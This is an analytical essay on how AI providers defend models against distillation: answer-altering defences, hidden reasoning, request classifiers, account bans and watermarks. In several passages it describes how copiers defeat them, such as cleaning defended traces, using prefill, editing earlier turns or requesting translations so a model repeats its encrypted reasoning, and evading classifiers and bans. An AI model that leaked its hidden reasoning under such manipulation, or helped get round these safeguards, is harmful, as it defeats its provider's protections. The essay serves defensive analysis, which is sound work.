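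Jiang suggests that coding scores stayed high because a student that copies working code also copies the reasoning it contains. This is plausible, and worrying for anyone who wants to protect cyber skills. But the student could already code well, and for coding Jiang compared the students trained on altered answers only with one trained on unaltered answers, not with the same model before training. If distillation had added little to the student's coding ability, there was little for the defences to prevent. The coding scores also differ very little. The test has 164 problems, so the gap between 91.5% and 93.9% is four problems.

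### What a more determined copier can do

The copier in Jiang's experiments was as simple as possible. Libon and colleagues instead varied how many requests the copier could send (its query budget) and what the API allowed (its interface profile), while keeping the number of different prompts (its data budget) fixed. They didn't count local work, such as cleaning up the data, against the copier's budgets, because the provider can't limit it.

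They recreated the original test of antidistillation sampling, with 5,231 GSM8K problems, and gave the copier a little more to work with at each stage. They only considered settings where the teacher kept at least 70% accuracy, because customers probably wouldn't accept less.

At first, the copier could ask each question only once, as in the original test, but could clean up the answers. Defended answers often contain long repetitions, which a short program can delete. Deleting them was enough to raise the student's accuracy above its level before distillation at every setting, including some where the original test had suggested that training on the defended answers would lower it. Repeating failed questions and skipping others, while keeping the total number of queries the same, added little.

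A larger query budget helped much more. With twice as many queries as problems, the student almost fully recovered at the three mildest settings.

Libon and colleagues suggest that a fair query budget is the number of queries an honest customer would need. If every attempt had a 70% chance of being right, a customer would need $1/0.7 \approx 1.43$ attempts per problem on average, or about 7,500 queries for the whole set. A stronger defence makes more answers wrong, which gives everyone, including the copier, a reason to ask again. With a budget calculated this way from the teacher's actual failures, the student recovered almost completely at the stronger settings too.

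This assumes the copier knows which answers are wrong. That is reasonable for school mathematics, where the answers are published, and for code, which the copier can run, but less so for open-ended research questions.

In the last test, the copier could dictate the first word of each answer, using a feature called prefill. Libon and colleagues always used the word "First". Starting with a sensible word makes the teacher less likely to produce nonsense. This added about five percentage points, and with enough queries the student recovered almost fully at every setting they considered. DeepSeek's API offers prefill, while Anthropic removed it from Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 onwards. A provider could therefore block prefill, but copiers could still send extra queries and tidy the answers.

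### The distillation game

Allouah and colleagues gave the copier no new queries at all. It could only decide how much attention to pay to each answer it already had. They described the contest as a minimax game, in which the provider chooses the defence that leaves it best off after the copier has made its best reply:

$$\min_{\pi_{\text{rel}}}\; \max_{\pi_{\text{eff}}}\; \mathbb{E}\big[v(x,y)\big] \quad\text{with}\quad \mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{rel}}\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) \le \varepsilon,\;\; \mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{eff}}\,\|\,\pi_{\text{rel}}) \le \rho$$

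The original teacher is $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and the provider releases an altered version, $\pi_{\text{rel}}$. The copier selects from the released answers and trains the student on the result, $\pi_{\text{eff}}$. The value $v(x,y)$ is how much the answer $y$ to the prompt $x$ helps the student, and the provider and copier compete over its average. KL, averaged here over prompts, measures how far one set of probabilities departs from another, so $\varepsilon$ limits how much the provider may alter its answers and $\rho$ limits how selective the copier can be.

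When one side's choice is fixed, the other's best reply has a simple form:

$$\pi^{*}_{\text{eff}}(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{rel}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\beta v(x,y)} \qquad\qquad \pi^{*}_{\text{rel}}(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{-\lambda v(x,y)}$$

The copier gives more weight to answers that teach more, and the provider makes those answers rarer. The limits $\rho$ and $\varepsilon$ determine the strengths $\beta$ and $\lambda$. If an answer's value is how much it would reduce the stand-in's loss, the provider's formula becomes the rule that antidistillation sampling approximates. If the value is instead the gap between the teacher's and the stand-in's log-probabilities, the formula becomes Product-of-Experts.

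Suppose a copier has a clear solution with a value of 4, a rambling one with a value of 2, and a spoiled one that mostly repeats the word "raiding", with a value of −6. At $\beta = 0.5$, the formula gives them about 73%, 27% and 0.5% of the weight, so the copier learns almost nothing from the spoiled solution even though it still has it.

Allouah and colleagues tested this with the same teacher, stand-in and student as Savani and colleagues did. In the table, the passive student weights every answer equally, and the adaptive student uses the formula.

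| Test and defence | Teacher | Passive student | Adaptive student |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, none | 87% | 57% | 57% |
| GSM8K, antidistillation sampling | 82% | 34% | 52% |
| GSM8K, Product-of-Experts | 82% | 39% | 49% |
| MATH, none | 62% | 15% | 15% |
| MATH, antidistillation sampling | 61% | 9% | 13% |
| MATH, Product-of-Experts | 60% | 9% | 13% |

Adapting gave the student relative accuracy gains of about 50% on both GSM8K and MATH against antidistillation sampling. The gains against Product-of-Experts were 26% on GSM8K and 44% on MATH. Adapting made almost no difference without a defence, so the copier was recovering what the defence had hidden, not just training better.

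On GSM8K, antidistillation sampling now lowers both the teacher's and the student's accuracy by about five percentage points. A provider would hardly accept that trade-off. These figures may also overstate how well the defences work, because a real copier could choose its weights, ask more questions and clean up the answers.

The copier also has two advantages. It acts after seeing the defended answers, and it can test how well they teach its own student, while the provider has to guess using a stand-in for that student. The choice of stand-in can change how much the defence harms the teacher. When Allouah and colleagues switched to a smaller model from the same family and kept the defence at the same strength, the teacher's accuracy fell sharply, to 21%, and they had to retune the defence.

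Discarding obviously bad traces was much less effective than weighting them. On GSM8K, discarding them gained the student 2.6 points against antidistillation sampling, and the adaptive student still finished 15.7 points ahead. Libon and colleagues succeeded with simple tidying, but they deleted only the repetitions and kept the rest of each trace.

### What survives further training

A copier can also repair the damage with later training. Javaheri and colleagues trained a small student on answers from antidistillation sampling at three strengths, which lowered the teacher's accuracy by 10%, 30% and 86% of its normal value. They then trained the student further with reinforcement learning. At the two lower strengths, it did almost as well as a student trained on clean answers and better than one trained only with reinforcement learning, so the altered answers still helped. At the highest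 strength the damage lasted, but the teacher was also useless to customers.

Their explanation is that distillation and reinforcement learning do different jobs. Training on a teacher's answers widens the range of problems a student can solve at least occasionally. Reinforcement learning then makes those solutions reliable, because it rewards the attempts that succeed. If a student solves a problem with probability $p$ on each try, the chance of at least one success in $k$ tries is

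$$1 - (1-p)^k$$

If each try succeeds with probability $p = 0.05$, the chance of at least one success in 64 tries is about 96%, so there is nearly always a success to reward. With $p = 0.001$, the chance is only 6%. A defence that lowers $p$ from 0.5 to 0.05 therefore looks very effective in an ordinary test but barely hinders a copier who continues training.

### Useful to a reader, useful to a student

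All these defences face the same difficulty, because a student learns from the same features that people value in an answer, namely that it is correct and shows how to reach the result. Jiang concludes from the paraphrasing results that any change that keeps an answer correct and preserves its meaning also keeps most of its value for training. This conclusion rests on observations of one pair of models, not a proof, but the later experiments mostly agree with it.

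The tension is only partial, because a person can skip a digression or ignore a stray "fiber", while a student model in training adjusts its weights to fit every word. Antidistillation sampling and style steering both depend on this difference.

But a copier can have another model read the altered answers first. If a person can follow an altered answer, a competent language model probably can too, and it can write out a clean version for the student. Qwen2.5-14B undid the style steering this way. The rewriting model only has to follow the solution, not solve the problem itself, so it can be much weaker than the teacher. It still has to be reasonably good, because when Ma and colleagues tried an older paraphrasing tool on their rewritten traces, it made the students worse.

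Removing the reasoning from answers should be taken more seriously than the other defences, mainly because information that was never in the answer is much harder to restore. Companies already hide or summarise the reasoning in their products. But customers lose it too, and Javaheri and colleagues point out that a proof with missing steps is worse for a researcher as well as for a copier.

Withholding information makes more sense where few customers need it. Javaheri and colleagues cite Claude Fable 5's refusal to answer some cybersecurity questions, which reportedly defeated one attempt to distil its cyber skills. The model refused dangerous requests rather than disguising its answers, and this approach leaves ordinary coding and mathematics skills unprotected.

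### Small models and school mathematics

The evidence comes from a narrow set of experiments. Savani, Ma, Libon, Allouah and their colleagues all used the same 7-billion-weight teacher, with Llama-3.2-3B as a student, and worked mostly with GSM8K and MATH. Tests of newer defences are similar. *Answer-then-Edit* (2026) uses the same teacher, and *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) also uses GSM8K and MATH, along with a general multiple-choice test.

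MATH is a poor test for the weakest student models. Llama-3.2-3B reaches only about 15% after training on clean traces, so no defence can remove more than a few points of useful skill. Allouah and colleagues had already found that the same model reached 11% when it trained on final answers alone. It reaches 9% when it trains on traces produced with antidistillation sampling, so a passive copier would do better to discard the reasoning and train only on the answers.

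A few studies ran broader tests. In *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (2025), Ding and colleagues trained students with up to 32 billion weights and tested them on olympiad-level mathematics, programming and graduate-level science. Their method removes a model's remarks to itself and moves each conclusion ahead of the steps that lead to it. Ma and colleagues judge that it preserves meaning well but does little to stop distillation. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026) includes a coding test alongside GSM8K and MATH. Its method reduced how much students gained from the teacher's answers, but they still improved.

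Nobody knows whether these defences would work better or worse on frontier models. Ma and colleagues found that stronger students lost more from rewritten traces, while Ngo and Chattopadhyay found that their strongest student lost less from altered styles. The two results are compatible, because a strong student can lose more than a weak one when reasoning is missing but may lose less when it is only untidy.

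None of these experiments covers long hacking tasks, which matter more for safety than the tasks tested. In a long hacking task, a model tries a command, reads the result and changes its plan over hundreds of steps. Altering a record of these steps may be harder than altering a mathematics solution, because the commands have to work. But a student model may need many more examples of such tasks, so spoiling some of them could do more damage.

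The weaknesses of these defences are better established than their strengths. A successful attack on a small model is enough to show that a defence can fail. But if a defence works on school problems against a copier that makes no attempt to get around it, we still know little about how well it would work against Alibaba.

### Raising the cost of copying

A defence can be worth using even if it doesn't stop copying. Ngo and Chattopadhyay present theirs as a way to raise the copier's costs. Banned copiers know that the provider has found them, and they can open another account cheaply. If the provider quietly sends worse answers instead, the copier keeps paying and may discover the problem only after training.

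Anthropic seems to have tried something like this. According to Libon and colleagues, leaked source code for its programming tool Claude Code contained a feature that added descriptions of non-existent tools to the model's instructions. A student model trained on recordings of those sessions would presumably have learned to call those tools.

These defenses add a modest amount of work for the copier. Antidistillation sampling at mild settings means the copier needs roughly twice as many queries. If the provider alters the style of its answers, the copier has to run every answer through a rewriting model. Ngo and Chattopadhyay did this with a model that anyone can download. Doubling the queries also helps the provider because heavier traffic is easier to detect.

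Altering answers can easily burden the provider more than the copier. Using antidistillation sampling for everyone would nearly triple the time needed to generate each answer, in order to double the number of queries a few copiers need. Cheap alterations for flagged accounts make better economic sense, but they depend on catching most of the copier's accounts, and a provider that can do that could close those accounts instead.

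Secrecy may not last long either. A copier can send the same prompts from an old account and a new one and compare the answers, or train a small student on a sample before buying more. In these experiments, training a student on about 5,000 answers was enough to reveal the effect of a defence. DeepSeek's campaign in July averaged about 860,000 exchanges a day, so DeepSeek could have run that check on less than 1% of a day's collection.

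## What does hiding reasoning and screening users achieve?

The companies that sell the strongest models rely less on altering answers than on hiding most of the model's reasoning and trying to keep copiers off the service. Anthropic was already doing both during Alibaba's huge campaign in the summer of 2026, so the early versions clearly didn't stop all copying. Anthropic and OpenAI strengthened their defences that autumn and published figures on the results.

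### Summaries in place of traces

Some providers used to show their models' reasoning. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* says that prominent early research on reasoning built on Google's Gemini, and suggests that Google soon stopped showing Gemini's reasoning traces because it feared distillation. Customers now typically get a short summary and the final answer.

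*Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, 许's report for a Chinese financial news site, gives Anthropic's own measurement of how much summarising reasoning traces weakens a student model trained on them. A student trained on full traces from Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of 500 real software problems, while one trained on summarised traces scored 71.8%. OpenAI's experiment with student models found a gap of similar size on ExploitBench.

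How much hiding the reasoning traces hurts a copier depends on the student's score before distillation, which the paper doesn't report. If the student started at 50%, full traces added 30.4 percentage points and summaries added 21.8, so hiding the traces removed 28% of the benefit. If it started at 70%, hiding them removed 83%.

A copier can also ask for reasoning in the visible answer. Anthropic reported in February that DeepSeek had Claude imagine the reasoning behind a finished response and write it out step by step. Alibaba's fixed prompt had a similar purpose. The text may not match Claude's original reasoning, but this probably matters little, since student models in earlier experiments learned from synthetic traces and even from wrong ones. Encryption can't prevent this kind of copying, and a provider that refused every request to explain an answer would lose many honest customers.

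### How hidden reasoning gets out

In a long conversation, a model needs access to its earlier reasoning. Anthropic's API returns that reasoning in an encrypted "thinking block", which the customer can store but can't read. The customer's program sends the block back with the next message, and the API decrypts it for Claude.

Claude can read the hidden reasoning, though, and a copier may be able to get Claude to repeat it. OpenAI's models had the same weakness. OpenAI described a campaign, active since early July, whose operators manipulated their exchanges with the models until the models reproduced the protected reasoning. The operators did this without breaking OpenAI's encryption or getting into a database. In August 2026, researchers showed that outsiders could cheaply recover hidden reasoning from several providers.

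Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, a help page for developers, explains that copiers often edit the earlier part of a conversation to make Claude print its reasoning. The API now checks that each thinking block comes back with the same messages, tools and system prompt (the standing instructions) that produced it. If anything has changed, the API returns an error, unless the developer has set it to discard the block and continue. OpenAI's API discards the reasoning automatically, according to *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O’Shei, 2026).

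Legitimate programs also edit conversations. An agent that works for hours may condense old messages to save space, or gain a new tool halfway through. Discarding the blocks keeps such a program running, but Claude may then generate many more tokens, which the customer pays for. Anthropic offers a feature for condensing old messages and a way to change tools without editing earlier turns, so the burden should mostly be a one-time rewrite of the program.

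Anthropic applied the rule to four models, including Claude Opus 5.5, only for accounts created on or after 31 August 2026, because it saw the most abuse among new accounts. This spared existing customers but presumably made older accounts more valuable to copiers. The rule covers all users of Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2.

Some models also accept a thinking block only from the account that created it or a linked account, so a copier who loses an account can't keep trying with the saved transcripts on a new one. Anthropic also restricts moving reasoning from stronger models to weaker ones, because a copier would otherwise choose whichever model made it easiest to extract. The account rule also helps protect honest customers, who may share a transcript without realising that its encrypted parts contain private information.

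Anthropic also removed prefill, which let callers write the start of the model's reply and could help them distill the model. The model continues from the caller's words as if it had generated them, so the caller has unusual influence over the rest of the reply. Prefill also helps users get around refusals, so distillation may not have been the main reason for removing it. Developers lost a convenient way to keep answers in a fixed format.

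Reasoning can also leak through tools. A model writes the text it sends to a tool, such as a search query or the contents of a file, and a copier could try to get the model to include its reasoning in that text. O'Shei reports that OpenAI now scans this text for leaked reasoning before passing it on.

### Screening requests

Anthropic also screens requests to its main commercial models with a two-stage classifier. Such classifiers usually run a low-compute check on every request and a more careful one on those that look suspicious. According to 许, Anthropic's classifier has stopped attempts to have Claude translate its earlier reasoning into another language or write it inside particular tags. 杨 (2026), in *Anthropic 推出新防护措施，模型蒸馏攻击窃取数据量最高降低 99%*, reports that Anthropic considers the system roughly as robust as its safeguards against helping to make biological weapons.

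Both reports give a false-positive rate below 0.1%, without specifying what it is a percentage of. Since the classifier blocks requests, the figure is probably the share of legitimate requests that it blocks by mistake. That is very different from 0.1% of customers. At that rate, a program that sends 1,000 legitimate requests a day would lose one a day on average. If the mistakes fell at random, its chance of losing at least one on a given day would be

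$$1 - 0.999^{1000} \approx 63\%$$

In practice, the classifier's mistakes probably fall mostly on people whose work resembles copying. A teacher who asks for every step of a solution may trigger it repeatedly, while a company that uses Claude to sort invoices never does.

Customers also pay for the classifier's mistakes. Since 24 September 2026, Anthropic has charged for requests that a safeguard blocks if the safeguard's false-positive rate is below 0.1%. For most customers the wrongful charges are tiny, about $1 in every $1,000 spent if blocked requests cost as much as others. Accounts that keep trying to extract reasoning also face tighter usage limits, which could hurt a wrongly flagged customer more than the charges do.

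Charging for blocked requests makes bulk copying more expensive. Suppose each attempt costs 5 cents and the classifier stops 99 out of 100. A usable trace then costs $5. A million traces would cost $5 million, which might deter a company, but a thousand would cost only $5,000.

### Screening accounts

A single request rarely reveals a copier, so providers also compare accounts. DeepSeek's accounts were detectable because they sent identical patterns of requests at coordinated times and shared payment methods. By February, Anthropic had built tools to detect such coordination. It had also tightened identity checks for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes copiers used most often to set up false accounts. Stricter checks should stop someone with an invented start-up, but not someone who has bought or borrowed a real identity.

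Anthropic has banned tens of thousands of accounts, some less than two hours after they began extracting data. OpenAI bans thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week for distillation, according to DoNews' *OpenAI发布对抗性蒸馏防御措施，推理链提取成功率大幅下降* (2026).

These totals are hard to interpret, because copiers replace banned accounts and a rise in bans could mean more copying. How quickly accounts are banned matters more. The campaigns that Anthropic reported in February averaged about 670 exchanges per account. If accounts had been banned after a tenth as many exchanges, the copiers would have needed about 240,000 accounts instead of 24,000 to collect the same amount. Opening that many would have cost more and created more patterns to detect.

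Fast bans leave less time to check for mistakes, and mistakes can outnumber correct bans when copiers are rare. A hypothetical provider has a million accounts, 500 of which belong to copiers. If its detector flags 90% of copiers and 0.1% of honest customers, it will flag 450 copiers and about 1,000 honest customers.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copiers | 450 | 50 | 500 |
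| Honest customers | about 1,000 | about 998,500 | 999,500 |

The share of flagged accounts that belong to copiers is

$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.0005}{0.9 \times 0.0005 + 0.001 \times 0.9995} \approx 31\%$$

If the provider banned every flagged account, more than two thirds of the bans would hit honest customers. Catching more copiers would hardly change this, since even if the detector flagged all 500 copiers, they would make up only a third of flagged accounts. Reducing false alarms helps far more. At a false alarm rate of 0.01%, the detector would wrongly flag about 100 accounts, and 82% of flagged accounts would belong to copiers.

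A second check can achieve the same thing. Suppose the provider checks the flagged accounts for shared payment methods and finds them for 90% of the copiers and 1% of the honest customers. It could then ban 405 copiers and only about 10 honest customers, though it would miss 95 copiers.

That calculation assumes that the two checks are independent, which they often aren't. Honest customers of a proxy service may share accounts and payment methods with a copier. Some of these customers are breaking the provider's rules, but they may not know that anyone is using the service for distillation.

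The share of correct flags also depends on how common copiers are among the accounts the provider checks. If 24,000 of the million accounts belonged to copiers, about 96% of the original detector's flags would be correct. For this reason, Anthropic's decision to start enforcing its new rule on recently created accounts makes sense.

Account checks can't catch a company that copies a model by getting other people's conversations with it, as SenseTime did from data vendors and MiniMax probably did from its own proxy service. Most of those requests would have looked like ordinary use because they came from people doing ordinary work.

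### Fake tools

Providers can also set traps, such as the fake tool descriptions revealed when Claude Code's source leaked in March 2026. These probably wouldn't harm a student model much. A student learns from what the teacher does, so it would learn to call a fake tool only if Claude had sometimes called it in the sessions the copier recorded. A copier could also notice that a tool never returned anything useful and delete it. After the leak, copiers could look for the feature in the code.

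Fake tools might work better as evidence. If a rival's model tried to call a tool that had existed only in Claude Code's instructions, the rival would have trouble explaining where the name came from. But the names would have to be secret and unusual, and a leak makes it much easier for the rival to offer an innocent explanation.

### What the published results measure

| Provider | What it measured | Before | After |
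|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Attacks in internal tests that extracted reasoning from earlier prompts | 54.0% | 0.2% |
| OpenAI | Attacks in internal tests that extracted reasoning from the current request | 22.9% | 0.9% |
| Anthropic | Reasoning tokens that copiers extracted | 100% | 1 to 10% |

OpenAI's figures compare GPT-6 Astra, from September, with GPT-6.2 Astra, from November. DoNews reports the figures for the current request and says the tests used six attacking models. O'Shei reports the more widely quoted drop, from 54.0% to 0.2%, and says it applies to earlier prompts.

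In OpenAI's two results, success fell by a factor of 270 for earlier prompts and about 25 for the current request, probably because the defences work differently in each case. If a copier edits an earlier message, the API discards the reasoning that followed, so the model cannot reveal it. For the current request, the model needs its reasoning to answer, and only its training and the classifiers stop it from revealing that reasoning.

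Even at a success rate of 0.2%, a copier who made about 860,000 attempts a day, matching DeepSeek's July traffic on Claude, would get roughly 1,700 traces a day. But each trace would take about 500 attempts, giving the provider many chances to notice. Suppose each attempt carries a 1% risk of a ban. At the old success rate, a copier needed about two attempts per trace, and an account had a 98% chance of avoiding a ban during them. Over 500 attempts, that chance falls below 1%. Making extraction harder and banning accounts are therefore much more effective together than either is alone.

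The more serious problem is that 0.2% is an average over internal tests, as 日本時事新聞 notes. It could mean that every attack works once in 500 tries, or that one attack in 500 works every time. In the second case, a copier who found that attack could use it until OpenAI noticed. DoNews also lists adversarial training (training a model against attacks) among the defences. If the test attacks resembled the training attacks, the score would overstate the protection against the new attacks that real copiers keep inventing.

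Anthropic's figure has the advantage of coming from real campaigns, though Anthropic calls the evidence early. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that the 90 to 99% reduction is in reasoning tokens. The figure therefore excludes final answers, grades and practice tasks, all of which Chinese developers had collected from Claude.

Anthropic can also count only the extraction it detects, so its measured total would fall if a copier switched to an unrecognised method and kept copying. Anthropic's range is wide too, since a copier left with 10% of the old volume has ten times as much as one left with 1%.

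### Less data, but how much less ability?

A student model usually learns the most from its first examples, so cutting its data by 99% would usually cut what it learns by less than that. A copier who used to collect a million traces would still get 10,000, more than ten times as many as Hu and colleagues needed for notable gains in reasoning.

A copier who loses the reasoning traces still has the summaries and answers. Reinforcement learning may make up much of the difference, as it did for Javaheri and colleagues' student models. A copier with plenty of chips can do more of it.

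The defences also don't affect data that copiers already hold. Alibaba can keep training on its 151 million exchanges for as long as they are useful. Better protection matters most for skills that appear only in newer models, and it should become more useful as the old data goes out of date.

The loss of ability could be larger for long programming and hacking tasks, which may take far more examples to learn. To find out, Anthropic could train one student model on the amount of data that copiers used to get and another on the amount they get now, then compare the two on hacking tasks. This would be more informative than another count of tokens or banned accounts.

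Copiers can also switch to a provider with weaker defences, so Anthropic published its methods and urged other companies to adopt similar ones. It says it has given up "meaningful revenue" by turning away copiers' traffic, which amounted to trillions of tokens. A smaller provider that needs the money may be less willing to turn away a large customer.

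## Can watermarks show that one model was trained on another?

Some copying will get past any screening, so providers also want to prove afterwards that a rival trained on their model's answers. Account records show what a copier collected, but not what it did with the data. A watermark could help show that the data was used for training, but only if the pattern in the teacher model's answers passes to the student model.

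### Green words and red words

Researchers first designed watermarks to identify machine-written text. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping et al., 2023) proposed the version that most later work builds on. Before the model chooses each word, a program combines the previous word with a secret key and uses the result to split the vocabulary into a green list and a red list. The split looks random, but anyone with the key can reproduce it. The program then adds a small bonus $\delta$ to the raw score of every green word, and the model picks a word as usual.

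Suppose that after "She stirred sugar into her", the word "tea" is green and "coffee" is red. If their scores are 4 and 6, a bonus of 2 for the green word makes them equal and raises the probability of "tea" from 12% to about 50%. If only one word makes sense, its score is so far ahead that the bonus changes almost nothing. This keeps the text correct, but text that must be exact, including much computer code, carries little of the watermark.

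To test a text, the key holder recreates the lists and counts the green words. If the green list contains a share $\gamma$ of the vocabulary, and $G$ of the text's $T$ words are green, then

$$z = \frac{G-\gamma T}{\sqrt{T\gamma(1-\gamma)}}$$

The top line is the number of green words beyond what chance would produce, and the bottom line is the typical size of random variation. With $\gamma = 0.5$, an unmarked text of 200 words should contain about 100 green words, give or take 7. If it contains 130,

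$$z = \frac{130-100}{\sqrt{50}} \approx 4.2$$

Kirchenbauer and colleagues used a threshold of 4, which unmarked text exceeds about 3 times in 100,000. Their marked 200-token passages averaged about 160 green tokens, and the test detected 98.4% of these passages.

### SynthID-Text

The green list raises the chance of tea from 12% to about 19%, averaged over all the ways the key could colour the two words. SynthID-Text, which Dathathri and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in *Nature* in 2024, leaves each word's average chance unchanged. It draws several candidates from the model's probabilities and runs a knockout tournament between them, in which the key and the preceding words determine which one wins.

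For example, in a tournament with one match, the program draws two words, each with an 88% chance of being coffee and a 12% chance of being tea. The key gives each word a score of 0 or 1, the higher score wins, and a coin toss settles ties.

| Scores from the key | Chance that the model writes "tea" |
|---|---|
| Tea 1, coffee 0 | 22.6% |
| Tea 0, coffee 1 | 1.4% |
| Both 0 | 12% |
| Both 1 | 12% |

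The four cases are equally likely, and their average is exactly 12%. The text looks ordinary to readers, but someone with the key can check whether high-scoring words turn up too often.

DeepMind tried the method on nearly 20 million live Gemini responses. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) reports that users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings showed no statistically significant difference between the marked and unmarked models. The trial is good evidence that the mark doesn't annoy users, but it didn't involve training student models.

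Anthropic now uses a version of SynthID-Text in Claude to comply with the EU's AI Act, which requires providers to mark AI-generated content. The mark is therefore also in the outputs that copiers collect, with some exceptions. Alibaba gathered its 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026, before the marking began in August. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* also warns that some older models, such as Claude Opus 4.6, may not reliably produce the mark if the customer changes the temperature.

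### Does the student inherit the mark?

In *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*, Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) tested whether a green-list mark passes to a student. A Llama 2 chat model wrote 100,000 instructions with answers, and the researchers trained a student, the first Llama model, on mixtures with different proportions of marked and unmarked versions. They called the mark "radioactive" because it left a detectable trace in the student.

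The trace is faint, so the tester needs a lot of text. If a student uses green words more often than chance by a small amount $\varepsilon$, the number of words needed to reach $z = 4$ is about

$$T = \frac{16\,\gamma(1-\gamma)}{\varepsilon^2}$$

With $\gamma = 0.5$, detecting the watermark in a student that writes 51% green words requires a sample of 40,000 words. If the share is 50.5%, the sample has to be four times as large.

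Simply collecting the student's answers doesn't work well either, because the lists change with the preceding words and the student has learned to prefer green words only in contexts it saw during training. Sander and colleagues therefore concentrated on contexts common in the teacher's marked text. When they had the student's weights, they ran marked text through the student and recorded which word it predicted at each point. When they had only an API, they sent it similar prompts and scored about 600,000 tokens of its answers, which they estimated would take around 10,000 queries.

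The table shows how little marked data was needed for strong evidence. The p-value is the probability that a student never exposed to the mark would score at least as high.

| What the teacher's owner has | Student's weights available | Only an API |
|---|---|---|
| Records of the answers the copier received | 1% marked, p below 10⁻³⁰ | 1% marked, p below 10⁻¹⁰ |
| No such records | 5% marked, p below 10⁻⁵ | about 10% marked, p below 10⁻⁵ |

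Sander and colleagues consider the lower row more realistic, because copiers hide by using other people's accounts. But a provider that has already traced a campaign, as Anthropic says it has, may fall between the two rows. Many of the accused Chinese developers publish their models' weights, which allows the stronger test.

A watermark test can wrongly suggest that a model was trained on marked text. When a prompt contains marked text, any model may repeat phrases from it and appear to have the mark. In the API test, this gave students that had never trained on marked text average p-values below 10⁻³⁰. After the researchers stopped counting repeated phrases and contexts that appeared in the prompt, the average was 0.42, close to the 0.5 expected by chance. *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (2025) describes another source of false positives. If the provider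 doesn't apply the mark word by word, a model with a similar writing style can favour green words even if it never trained on marked text.

### Why the design of the mark matters

A watermark that is easy to detect in text may be barely detectable in a student model trained on that text. Sander and colleagues trained the student entirely on watermarked text and varied how many preceding tokens determined the green list.

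| Preceding tokens used | Typical p-value in the student |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻⁴⁴ |
| 2 | 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 4 | 0.04 |

With a longer context, each combination of words appears less often in training, so the student has fewer chances to learn which word the key favours. The original text remained easy to identify at all three context lengths. Anthropic hasn't disclosed the context length of Claude's watermark, so outsiders can't estimate how well it would transfer.

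Marks that leave the odds unchanged are harder for a student to learn, but students can still learn them. *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models* (2023), by Gu and colleagues, found that students could learn three kinds of mark well enough for their own text to test as marked, but that they needed more examples when the mark distorted the text less. *TextSeal* (2026), a paper from Meta by Sander, Chang and colleagues, found that all three marks tested, including SynthID-Text, passed to students.

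### Marks designed to be learned

*Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (Xu, Robey and colleagues, 2026) presents a watermark designed specifically for students. It adapts antidistillation sampling, which uses a stand-in model to find words that would make a student worse. The provider instead looks for words that would make a student more likely to write green words later.

If the stand-in gives word $w$ the probability $q_w$, and all the green words together the probability $L$, the adjustment to the teacher's score is proportional to

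$$\Delta_w = \begin{cases} q_w(1-L) & \text{if } w \text{ is green} \\ -\,q_w L & \text{if } w \text{ is red} \end{cases}$$

In this example the probabilities are invented.

| | coffee | tea | shoe |
|---|---|---|---|
| List | red | green | green |
| Stand-in's probability | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Ordinary green-list bonus | 0 | δ | δ |
| Adjustment from the new method | −0.21 | +0.175 | +0.035 |

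An ordinary green list gives "tea" and "shoe" the same bonus. The new method gives "tea" a bonus five times as large, because a student model is more likely to learn a word that it already considers fairly probable. The new method also degrades the text less.

Xu and colleagues compared the two methods on school mathematics, adjusting the strength of each so that the teacher scored about 66%. The student was a different model from the stand-in, and the tester could see only the student's text. The new method identified 55% of the students trained on marked answers, compared with 24% for the green list, without wrongly flagging any of 100 students trained on unmarked answers.

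This is an improvement, but it isn't good enough to justify an accusation. Zero false alarms in 100 tries is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3%. The mark also greatly lowered the teacher's score on these problems, which Allouah and colleagues measured at 87% for the same model without any defence. A provider could mark only the answers it gives to suspicious accounts, to spare everyone else, but a copier would then mix marked and unmarked answers. When Xu and colleagues tested such mixtures, the evidence weakened as the marked share fell, and at low shares neither method worked well.

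### Comparing keys instead of counting words

Chang, Elsahar and colleagues (2026), in *Watermark Basins*, also from Meta, found a more sensitive way to test a student when only its text is available. Their method looks at how the student's answers would change another model:

1. The provider has the teacher answer a set of questions under the real key, and again under many decoy keys that it has never used for customers.
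2. For each set of answers, it calculates the direction in which training on them would move the weights of a small probe model. It does the same with the suspect's answers.
3. It removes the directions that unmarked models have in common, which mostly reflect the subject and the format.
4. It ranks the keys by how closely their directions match the suspect's.

If the suspect never trained on marked answers, the real key is no more likely to come first than any decoy. The p-value is therefore

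$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of decoys that match at least as well as the real key}}{\text{number of decoys} + 1}$$

With 999 decoys, the lowest possible value is 0.001.

The researchers distilled 1,200 students from a DeepSeek model on mathematical reasoning. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, they got these detection rates:

| Preceding tokens used by the mark | Counting favoured words | Comparing keys |
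|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29% | 79% |
| 3 | 1.3% | 45% |

The method solves much of the problem with longer contexts, though it still misses more than half of the students at a context length of three. The tester must also guess which skill the copier wanted, because a negative result for mathematics doesn't rule out distillation of coding.

Two other papers extend watermarking to copiers who don't train directly on a provider's answers. In *Radioactive Feedback* (2026), the student model sees only the scores that a teacher model gives its work, a kind of training that watermarks had seemed unable to cover. The scores slightly favour certain forms of answer and ways of solving a problem, and the student picks up those preferences.

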